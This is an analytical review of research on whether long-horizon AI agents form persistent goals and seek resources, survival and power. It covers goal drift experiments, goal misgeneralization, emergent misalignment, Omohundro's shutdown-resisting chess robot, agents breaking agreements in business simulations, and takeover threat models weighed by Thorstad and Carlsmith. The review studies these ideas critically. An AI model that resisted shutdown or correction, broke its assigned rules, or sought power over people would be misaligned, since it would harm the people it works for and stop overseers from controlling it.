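Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that on long tasks the two premises almost always hold together. He uses "wants" in a behaviourist sense: an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. As with Dennett's test, its inner states don't matter. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to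 the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

A system must replan to finish a long task in a large and surprising world. If each obstacle also changed its target, it would rarely reach the one it started with. A system that reliably finishes such tasks must therefore keep redirecting itself towards some target, which is what Soares means by wanting. He calls the connection between this ability and wanting almost tautological.

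He also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the system's goal need not be the one developers trained it on or asked for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people invented birth control and ended up wanting other things, such as good meals, warmth at night and admiring friends.

The first claim is convincing for as long as the task lasts, but we can infer much less from it about what the system will do afterwards or what else it wants. A reviewer of the essay pointed out that an AI could want both to complete a long task and to act with integrity, and that integrity could take priority whenever the two conflict.

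Some evidence links adaptability to success on long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. But better models tend to be better at most things, which could alone explain the correlation, and the test measured adaptability, not how firmly a model keeps to a goal.

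### Persistence that ends with the task

An agent may be very persistent until a job is done and then stop. K. Eric Drexler based his picture of advanced AI on this possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described highly capable AI services that each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together they could do what people imagine a superintelligent agent doing, although none of them would need a long-term goal.

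Paul Christiano made a related objection in the comments on Soares's essay. If a system "wants" something only in the sense that it proposes good, adaptable strategies when prompted to pursue it, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do that. He thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between two meanings of "want". Another commenter gave the example of a chess program, which plans its moves well but does nothing to stop you from flipping over the board.

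One reply was to look at the whole system. A language model may have no goals about the outside world, but if software keeps prompting it for the next step towards profit, the combined system pursues profit. That seems right, though it doesn't fully answer Christiano, because the system's owner might still be able to edit the prompt.

Experiments suggest that ordinary software can supply much of an agent's persistence. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a quota, such as finding 100 files of a certain kind in a code repository, and checked each submission with a separate program. The individual items were fairly easy. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 met many quotas of 50 items, but only 3 of 9 quotas of 100 in each condition.

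GPT-5.4 met 30.6 per cent of its quotas in a simpler setup, and 69.4 per cent with software that recorded its searches and submissions and kept it from stopping early. Blocking early stops without keeping those records did not make the agents reliable at meeting large quotas. The agents often lost track of the work, which is a different problem from giving up the goal. The operator can read the records or switch the software off.

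Training can also make a model itself more persistent, sometimes where developers don't want it to be. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models trained with different horizons, labelled from 4K to 16K. The 16K model was the most persistent at recovering from setbacks, but it also kept working on tasks it had already solved. It would write a working script, notice a small formatting problem and break the script while fixing that problem. On one text-editing task, the 8K model succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, while the 16K model succeeded in 3 of 8 and took nearly twice as many rounds of work.

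Eight attempts is a very small sample, but the result gives Soares some support, because training a model to recover from obstacles seems to have produced a general tendency to keep going. That tendency stayed within the assigned task, though, as Drexler would hope.

Developers may also have reasons to remove the boundary. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes a long task, after which the agent stops, from persistent operation, in which its state carries over and influences what it does later. It proposes giving agents an adaptive "drive" that affects whether they continue, stop or change course across tasks. This could be useful in defensive cybersecurity and in physical systems, where the work doesn't divide neatly into jobs. Running a business profitably doesn't divide neatly either, so an owner who wants to delegate all of it has a reason to give up the protection of bounded tasks.

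### Competence without the intended goal

Soares's second claim has a counterpart in experiments on goal misgeneralization. This happens when an AI in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to instill. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues published the best-known examples in 2022. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

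Training had rewarded getting the coin and going to the far end equally, so the agent's rewards did not show which goal the researchers intended. The failure became much less common when the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels.

In a second game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to pick up every one. When the researchers tested the agent in levels with plenty of keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. It behaved as if collecting keys were a final goal, although keys had been useful only for opening chests.

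In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that much follows for language models. He accepts that goals may misgeneralize to some degree, but expects the range of such errors to narrow as systems become more capable and train on more varied material. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed, it answered that this would be counterproductive because the game gives points for chests. He also argues that no known example comes close to the degree of misgeneralization needed to disempower humans.

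The CoinRun result with the moved coin supports his point about variety. His test of GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because it shows that the model understands the purpose of the game, not what it would pursue after being trained to play it. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also provides evidence that broad knowledge doesn't prevent strange generalization. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code supplied without warning to the user. The model then gave hostile answers to some unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

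However, the model gave such answers only some of the time, and none of them was a plan. This is evidence that training can give a language model tendencies nobody intended, but not that those tendencies amount to a stable goal. Thorstad's point that an extreme example is missing still stands.

### Keeping an assigned goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested more directly for goal drift, the gradual movement away from an assigned goal during a long task. They put language-model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks made it impossible to do both. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no direct order to switch.

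An agent's drift score compares the share of its budget it put into the right stocks with and without this pressure. If the agent invested 80 per cent correctly without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2.

When the instructions simply told the agents to maximise profits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was to minimise emissions, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The drift almost vanished when the researchers added that the stated goal was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

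In another experiment, the agents had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. The agents failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

In the first experiment, an agent could stick to its goal by repeating its earlier choices, but in the second it had to break the pattern. To test whether the agents were imitating their earlier behavior, Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier responses with meaningless text. The agents drifted more when there was more of this text to imitate, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If imitation is the explanation, some apparent commitment to a goal is only repetition, which would fail just when the agent needed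 a new plan. That would count against GOAL, at least for those models.

Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with seven newer models or variants and found practically no drift over 30 quarters. They then had each one take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted away from maximising profits while running it. In a separate test, they gave each model one goal for 15 quarters, then replaced it in the instructions without announcing the change.

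| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | After a change in its own instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Usually continued some of the drift | Kept the old goal |
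| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

In the hardest version, where GPT-4o mini had also pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in full within ten quarters. Most other models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first in the queue, most models recovered well after a similar handover. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

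The models that kept their old goal persisted in a way an owner would not want. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also be less corrigible, meaning less disposed to accept correction. But GPT-5.1 resisted the emails and followed the new instructions, so a model can resist drift and still accept correction. The models that kept the old goal may also never have noticed the change, which was unannounced.

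### Drift towards values from training

An agent can abandon its assigned goal because it has a more lasting one. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the rule.

With this pressure, GPT-5 mini was breaking the speed rule in every run by the ninth task, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. When the rule was to leave users' data unaltered to make it more useful, GPT-5 mini and Haiku often anonymised it anyway. Grok instead abandoned a rule that protected privacy. GPT-5 mini and Haiku gave up rules that opposed security or privacy much more readily than rules that protected them.

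The study used small codebases and only ten runs per condition, but it shows why a high drift score doesn't necessarily mean that a system has no persistent goal. GPT-5 mini didn't follow its instructions reliably, but it acted fairly consistently on a preference for security that it probably acquired in training. That preference matters more for GOAL than the instructions do, because the owner can't change it by editing a prompt. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals stated in prompts and that goals from training would be more worrying.

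It can also be hard to tell whether drift has occurred. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), evaluators have no accepted criterion for distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives. If the shop agent switches from mugs to candles, it has adapted well if the owner wanted profit, but it has drifted if she wanted a mug shop.

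### Consistent errors and erratic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran models on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the average result is from the correct one. Variance measures how much the results scatter around their own average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

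incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the shop should order 100 mugs a week. An agent that always orders 120 has a bias of 20 and no variance, so its error is 400 and its incoherence is 0. An agent that orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half is right on average, but its variance is 400 and its incoherence is 1. The errors are equally large, but only the first agent always errs in the same direction.

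Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, adapting the formula to each type of task. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions usually require more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but still more incoherent.

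Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what the goal was before they learned to pursue it consistently.

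Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This challenges the argument about control, because it implies that AI behaviour becomes less goal-directed on long tasks, where Soares expects it to be most goal-directed.

But incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise without behaviour becoming more erratic. Suppose an agent that should order 100 mugs orders either 100 or 120, with equal probability. Its squared bias and variance are both 100, so its incoherence is 50 per cent. A better agent orders 95 or 115 equally often. Its variance is still 100 but its squared bias is only 25, so total error falls from 200 to 125 while incoherence rises to 80 per cent. Models' time horizons have also grown quickly, so they now fail less often on tasks of a given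 length, whatever share of the remaining failures is erratic.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Hägele and colleagues believe their tests had no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where such a gap exists, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. CoinRun had such a gap, and an agent that runs past the coin every time has high bias and low variance. The study therefore provides little evidence about the failures that would support GOAL.

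An agent that pursues a fixed goal flexibly can produce inconsistent results. If it always pursues profit, it might fill the shop with mugs in one run and candles in another. A researcher who counted mugs would find a lot of variance, although the goal never changed. Testing whether the goal stays fixed therefore requires measuring the outcome the agent is pursuing, which in this case is profit.

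Some variance can also be corrected. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't average several attempts. It can often use feedback instead, but the agents repairing software also had feedback, and their errors still became more incoherent as they took more actions.

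### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) uses the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips to explain why Bostrom expects agents to keep their final goals. If the machine considers switching its goal to protecting ecosystems, it will judge the switch by whether it leads to more paperclips, so it will normally keep its original goal.

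The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can drop its goal without violating means-end rationality, which requires only that it take the means to the goals it has. A machine with the goal of making paperclips can go on making them as well as ever until it gives up that goal. Afterwards, it has no means-end reason to make any. So it never has the goal while failing to take the means to it. On their view, this holds even though keeping the goal would usually produce more paperclips.

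The argument is most convincing if the goal just disappears, and less convincing if the agent decides to give it up. For example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon might knowingly take a pill that will make him stop caring about finishing. He still wants to finish when he takes the pill, and taking it makes him less likely to do so.

One online reply to the paper says the dispute is about words, and that the systems to fear are those that care about an outcome the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, whatever we call that attitude. If a system ranks its actions by how well they serve an outcome, it will normally rank "stop caring about this outcome" very low, even if no norm forbids it. This seems the better answer, because GOAL predicts what systems do and doesn't require that doing otherwise be irrational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow,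 who thinks instrumental convergence is weaker than its supporters claim, still finds a bias towards preserving desires.

Even a system of this kind might sometimes change its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that makes itself value keeping its contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it.

Other systems may not rank all their options by one fixed goal. A commenter on Soares's essay observed that many human wants come and go without people trying to protect them, just as a pie business opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't. Another replied that the owner's wishes for money and status outlast the business. The trading experiments are similarly ambiguous. GPT-5.1 switched its priority from profits to emissions as soon as its instructions changed, which could mean that it had no lasting goal, or that its lasting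 goal was to follow its instructions.

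## Why planners that must cope with change may seek resources and survival

A new plan is useful only if the agent can carry it out. After the potter went out of business, the shop agent could consider a more expensive factory because it had money in the account and was still running. An agent that expects its circumstances to change therefore has a reason to save money and stay switched on before it knows what it will need them for. CONVERGENCE extends this reasoning to most capable planners with broad goals, because a few things are likely to be useful to them whatever they ultimately want.

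### The chess robot

Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist people who tried to turn it off, copy itself to other machines and steal resources. It would have a reason to resist being turned off even if its designers had given it no wish to live, because it can't play chess once it is off, and allowing that would score very badly against its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends, while very smart people kept arguing against it.

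Bostrom gives the same reason for survival but adds that the goal must extend far enough into the future for the agent to advance it by continuing to exist. A robot that only wants to win the current game has little reason to care what happens after the game ends. Bostrom also thinks that software might not need to protect any particular copy of itself, because it could make others. It would then matter only that some system with the same goal continued to exist.

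For goal-directed software, preserving the goal is more important than preserving the machine. If somebody changed a chess robot so that it also valued checkers, it would play less chess, so Omohundro concludes in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that the robot would resist the change. This prediction doesn't depend on whether giving up a goal would be irrational. The robot might accept a change if the alternative were worse. A very poor robot facing shutdown might let a marketer pay it to value the marketer's products, because it would then still play some chess.

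An agent that reasons better is more likely to choose plans that work. Omohundro points out that a system that makes its own algorithms more efficient benefits for the rest of its existence. But an error made during self-improvement, such as accidentally altering its goal, could last just as long. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely and make their goals explicit before they modify themselves.

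He also expects them to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in a circle without becoming better off, and other people could exploit this. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit an inconsistency may gain little by removing it, and thinking takes time and effort. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

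An agent may seek resources because almost any project needs space, time, matter and energy. Omohundro adds that an agent does not automatically care whom it hurts to get them. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep seeking resources. Bostrom describes one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again in case it made a mistake, then build better equipment to check the count. Each check would help less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had no better option.

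That condition matters because resources are rarely free. The shop agent, for example, would have to rent a second warehouse and fill it with mugs it might not sell. Bostrom acknowledges that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to get or use them easily, or that faces competitors of similar power. His conclusion that a superintelligence would expand through the reachable universe applies to an agent with no serious rivals and extremely cheap spacecraft.

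### Fast plans that depend on few people

*Instrumental Convergence*, a more recent version of the argument, also covers the kinds of plan an agent would prefer. It is on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They compare instrumental goals to petrol stations, where drivers stop on the way to many different destinations. They expect an artificial superintelligence to prefer plans that are more likely to work, and therefore, all else equal, fast plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions.

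Speed helps because a short plan leaves less time for something to go wrong. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each week of an event that ruins the plan for good. A plan that takes a week then succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, while one that takes 100 years succeeds about 0.5 per cent of the time. This applies only to setbacks the agent can't repair. A long plan may be quite safe if the agent can notice and correct problems.

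Yudkowsky and Soares also think a superintelligence might have to hurry because people could build another one. A rival might take some of the resources or even destroy the first system. The first system would not control when that happened, so it might act before it was ready.

The preference for depending on few others applies when all else is equal, but relying on others often has advantages. To make its own mugs instead of relying on potters, the shop agent would need a kiln, clay and someone to do the physical work. The potter's decisions are a risk to the agent, but his skill is also why a mug costs only £4. An agent that could do everything better and more cheaply by itself would have no such reason to rely on anyone. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about might be able to do this, but the agents now running shops clearly cannot.

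### Three kinds of power

Levinstein and Rushing base the case for convergence on the fact that circumstances change. They imagine two people travelling to the airport by bus. One has money for a taxi, and the other doesn't. The money makes a difference only if the bus breaks down, because then only the traveller who has it can switch to another plan.

Levinstein and Rushing call this advantage goal-robust power, which means being in a position to reach one's own goal under many possible circumstances. A chess player seeks this kind of power in the opening, when she can't foresee how the game will develop. She takes control of the centre and keeps her pieces mobile because that will help her against most of what her opponent might do. Near the end, when few pieces remain, she can often work out the moves that lead to checkmate and aim directly for it. Similarly, somebody who wants a sandwich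 and has the ingredients at home can simply make one.

Whether something gives an agent this kind of power depends on the agent's goal and abilities. Money does little for someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car helps someone get to work on time only if they can drive.

Resource-control power is control over things and people that matter to humanity. It is the kind of power that matters most for loss of control. The president of the United States and the head of a major corporation both have a great deal of it. Levinstein and Rushing exclude resources that don't affect our fate. An AI that controlled one of Jupiter's moons might be very well placed to reach some goal without threatening anyone, but an AI that controlled all the iron on Earth could largely decide what happened to us.

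An agent has goal-agnostic power if an observer with no idea of its goals would still expect it to achieve them, because its position would help with a wide range of goals. Survival helps with nearly all goals, money with many, and being president with fewer. A president can eat well and influence carbon emissions, but would find it hard to play professional baseball or avoid the media. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that nearly everyone would accept an easy $10 million, but many people would actively avoid becoming president.

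The taxi money gives the traveller goal-robust power, some goal-agnostic power because she could have spent it on other things, and almost no resource-control power. Someone who calls all three "power" could show that an AI would want something like taxi money and then conclude that it would want to control people.

### What the taxi money is worth

Levinstein and Rushing don't put numbers on the trip, but some invented ones show when a reserve is useful. Suppose the traveller has to catch a bus, a train and a shuttle, and that each works as planned with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Her chance of reaching the airport in time is

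0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

Now suppose she has enough taxi money to deal with a failure at any step, and that a taxi gets her there in three quarters of such cases. The probability that she gets through each step rises to

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95,

and her chance of completing the trip rises to 0.95³, or about 0.86. In general, if a plan has n steps that each succeed with probability p, and a reserve rescues a fraction r of the failures, the plan succeeds with probability

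[p + (1 − p)r]ⁿ.

Another traveller lives next to the airport, and her plan has one step, a short walk that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The same taxi money raises her chance of success by only 0.75 percentage points, to 99.75 per cent.

Getting the money may lower a traveller's chance of success by more than having it raises that chance. Suppose that going to a cash machine makes each traveller miss her flight 2 per cent of the time. The first traveller should still go, because the detour raises her chance from 51 to 84 per cent. The second should walk straight to the airport, because the detour would lower her chance from 99 to about 98 per cent.

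The number of reserves worth having depends on the length of the plan. In the next table, each step again has a 0.8 chance of success without help, and each additional reserve turns three quarters of the remaining failures into successes.

| Number of reserves | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that a 3-step plan succeeds | Chance that a 100-step plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.51 | Practically 0 |
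| 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.92 |

The three-step traveller gains little from more reserves after the second, but an agent with a 100-step plan still gains a lot from a fourth reserve. Broad strategic goals take a long time, so the reason to accumulate reserves is strongest for these goals, which are the kind that the argument about control concerns.

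The table probably overstates how much each extra reserve helps. Reserves often fail together, as when one traffic jam delays both the bus and the taxi. An agent that can retry a failed step also needs fewer reserves. Levinstein and Rushing note that some fragile plans are still worth attempting because they offer a small chance of enormous success.

### Whether a robust plan takes things from people

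The traveller can carry taxi money without depriving anyone of what they need. Levinstein and Rushing think a capable AI with a distant goal would predictably seek goal-robust power, but they think it is much less clear that it would seek resource-control power. That would depend on its goal, what it was good at and what it already had.

They imagine an agent that wants 100,000 followers on Twitter. It could become famous for something else first, get rich and pay people to follow it, learn to write scathing posts, or take over the world and force people to follow it. All four might work, but taking over the world isn't necessarily the best choice. Similarly, the shop agent could secure its supply of mugs by buying a pottery, but ordering from another potter would usually be better.

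Another of their examples is an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible. It needs computers, and if it worked backwards from its goal, it might see that seizing the factories that make chips would not be enough. Over a long period, it would need an economy that could produce chips, improve their designs and recover from disasters. An AI without a body might also want people around to trade with, since they could do physical work for it.

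This is a good reason to doubt that the AI would attack the economy, but a weaker reason to expect it to leave people in charge. It would value people as suppliers, and an adaptable agent replaces its suppliers when something better becomes available. Bostrom warns that an AI that cooperates only to compute more digits of π would turn on humanity as soon as it expected to get more digits that way.

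Levinstein and Rushing also describe circumstances in which taking over could be among an AI's best options. The AI might regard people, or another AI they might build, as a real threat to its survival. It might need huge amounts of a raw material that people also need. It might also kill people as a side effect of some project, as people kill animals when they develop land.

They conclude that we should be agnostic about whether an AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity, unless we know its goal and how it could reach that goal robustly. They consider an extremely high or low probability unreasonable, and their personal estimate is a 25 per cent chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that poses an existential threat. They did not calculate this figure, and somebody with different expectations about AI goals could reasonably choose another, but an estimate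 this high means that their agnosticism is far from reassuring.

### Thorstad's three claims

Even if power over people would help an AI reach its goal, it might not try to get it. Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together three claims:

- Goal Realization: several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
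- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's thesis claims that some things, such as resources and survival, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals (Goal Realization), and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them (Goal Pursuit). Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. For example, he has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

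Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim still. Nearly everyone pursues money to some extent, but far fewer people rob banks, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would find world domination unappealing, even if they expected to succeed.

Dung (2024) argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that a powerful misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. Thorstad's bank example shows why an action's usefulness isn't enough to conclude that an agent would take it. Dung could answer that he is talking only about misaligned systems, which might lack the scruples that stop Thorstad, but this answer works only if the misalignment is severe.

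Even if AI systems gain power, people may not lose it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether this would disempower humans. According to Thorstad, Bales distinguishes three senses of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

### How misaligned a system would have to be

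The argument from misalignment, as Thorstad calls it, is a common informal case for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It claims that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees, and that a degree small enough to make the first claim plausible may be too small to support the second. For example, an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would pose little danger.

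He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent cares far too little about whether humans lose power. In "rapid swamping", the agent may care about that, but it values something else so strongly that a feasible amount of that thing would outweigh the loss. Suppose the shop agent gives human disempowerment a value of minus one million and each mug sold a value of one. It would not disempower humanity to sell 1,000 extra mugs, but it would do so to sell two million.

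One way a system could end up with such values is reward mis-specification, which happens when developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. Thorstad mentions an agent that researchers rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Stuart Russell imagines a far worse case, in which people tell a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone several tumours to test drugs on them.

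Thorstad thinks that such examples assume a system with a very primitive understanding of instructions and morality. He told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This test is a good answer to the fear that a capable AI would fail to understand what people meant, but it has the same weakness as his test with the keys and chests. Thorstad also acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to tell us, so its answers couldn't settle the question.

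The business simulations test conduct more directly. In them, Claude Opus 5 repeatedly broke its agreements, although it could surely explain why people should keep their promises. That supports a modest version of Goal Pursuit, in which an agent seeks profit at the expense of others. But the victims were simulated customers and rival AI agents, and a company that behaved this way would be unpleasant without threatening humanity. Thorstad is right that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs much more support than this.

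### When power is easy to get

Carlsmith gives the best reply to Thorstad, though he concedes a good deal. In a February 2025 essay, he writes that people often leave instrumental convergence too vague, as he did in some of his earlier work. He thinks one has to compare an AI's best plan for gaining power in unintended ways, which he calls its best "rogue" option, with the best thing it could do otherwise, because having *some* incentive to seek power isn't enough.

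His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life (satisfaction), how much she wants the money on those terms (ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition) and how much she fears failure or prison (failure aversion). If S, A, I and F stand for these four quantities and p is her chance of success, a simplified version of the comparison is that she should steal if

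p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S.

Suppose she values her present life at 3, the money at 6, avoiding the lies and theft at 2 and avoiding failure at 5. With an even chance of success, the left side is −0.5, so she keeps her job. If success is 99 per cent certain, the left side rises to about 3.9, and she steals the money. But if she dislikes lying and stealing twice as much, so that I is 4, the left side is only about 1.9 at the same odds. She then stays honest even though she would almost certainly get away with the theft, which is Thorstad's position on the bank.

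Carlsmith uses the framework to explain why earlier writers found the argument so convincing. They often imagined a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system would hardly need to worry about failure, and its inhibitions would matter less because if it objected to one route, it could probably find another that it objected to less. It would then take over for even a slight advantage. If a takeover would be difficult, however, all four considerations matter, and we can't predict what the AI would do just by showing that power would be useful to it.

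The framework also helps explain why capable humans aren't all dangerously power-seeking, a question that 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists among the objections. Most people have tolerable lives, would probably fail if they tried to seize power, and would suffer if they failed. They also dislike much of what they would have to do to get it. An AI that was almost certain to succeed would lack some of these restraints, so the good behaviour of most people doesn't show that it would behave well.

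However, having many routes to power only helps an AI get around inhibitions about particular routes. Thorstad's objection also applies to inhibitions about the result, which is having power over others. Somebody who cares about other people's freedom won't want to rule them even if he could do so without lying to or hurting anyone. In Carlsmith's terms, such a person has little ambition, and an easier route doesn't increase it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers can give an AI a strong and lasting aversion to people losing control.

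In *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, Ngo argues that aligned goals have to generalise robustly enough to block the power-seeking strategies that instrumental reasoning leads to, and that this gets harder as the reasoning improves. A better planner will consider more plans, including kinds that its developers never thought to train it against. Thorstad expects greater capability to have the opposite effect, because a system that understands more will misinterpret its goals less. Both effects could be real, but an AI that understands an aversion to taking power must also keep acting on it when it finds a tempting new plan.

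Carlsmith doesn't think safety has to depend entirely on an AI's motives. People prevent crime partly by teaching children that it is wrong and partly by making it difficult, and he expects a similar combination to remain useful for AI. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence could take over easily if progress were extremely fast, but he is far from certain. Somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist by then, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the superintelligence. That would help only if the weaker systems didn't join it or seek power themselves.

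## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for CONVERGENCE informally, and some critics replied that such arguments merely project human ambition onto machines. Several researchers have since used mathematics to ask what an agent would probably do if we knew little or nothing about its goal.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares of MIRI, was an early attempt to formalize Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, which it called "intuitively compelling" but primarily philosophical. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the paper's subject as strategies that tend to be useful for most possible ends. The philosopher Christian Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that the model divides the environment into regions, and the agent decides how to distribute its resources among them. Fixed rules determine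 how each region changes and how many new resources the agent gets at the next step. Tarsney objects that a result with so many assumptions about the environment gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

### Power as average success

Most later theorems build on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. This model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action.

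A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. It multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 1, the agent weights rewards in the distant future almost as heavily as a reward at the next step.

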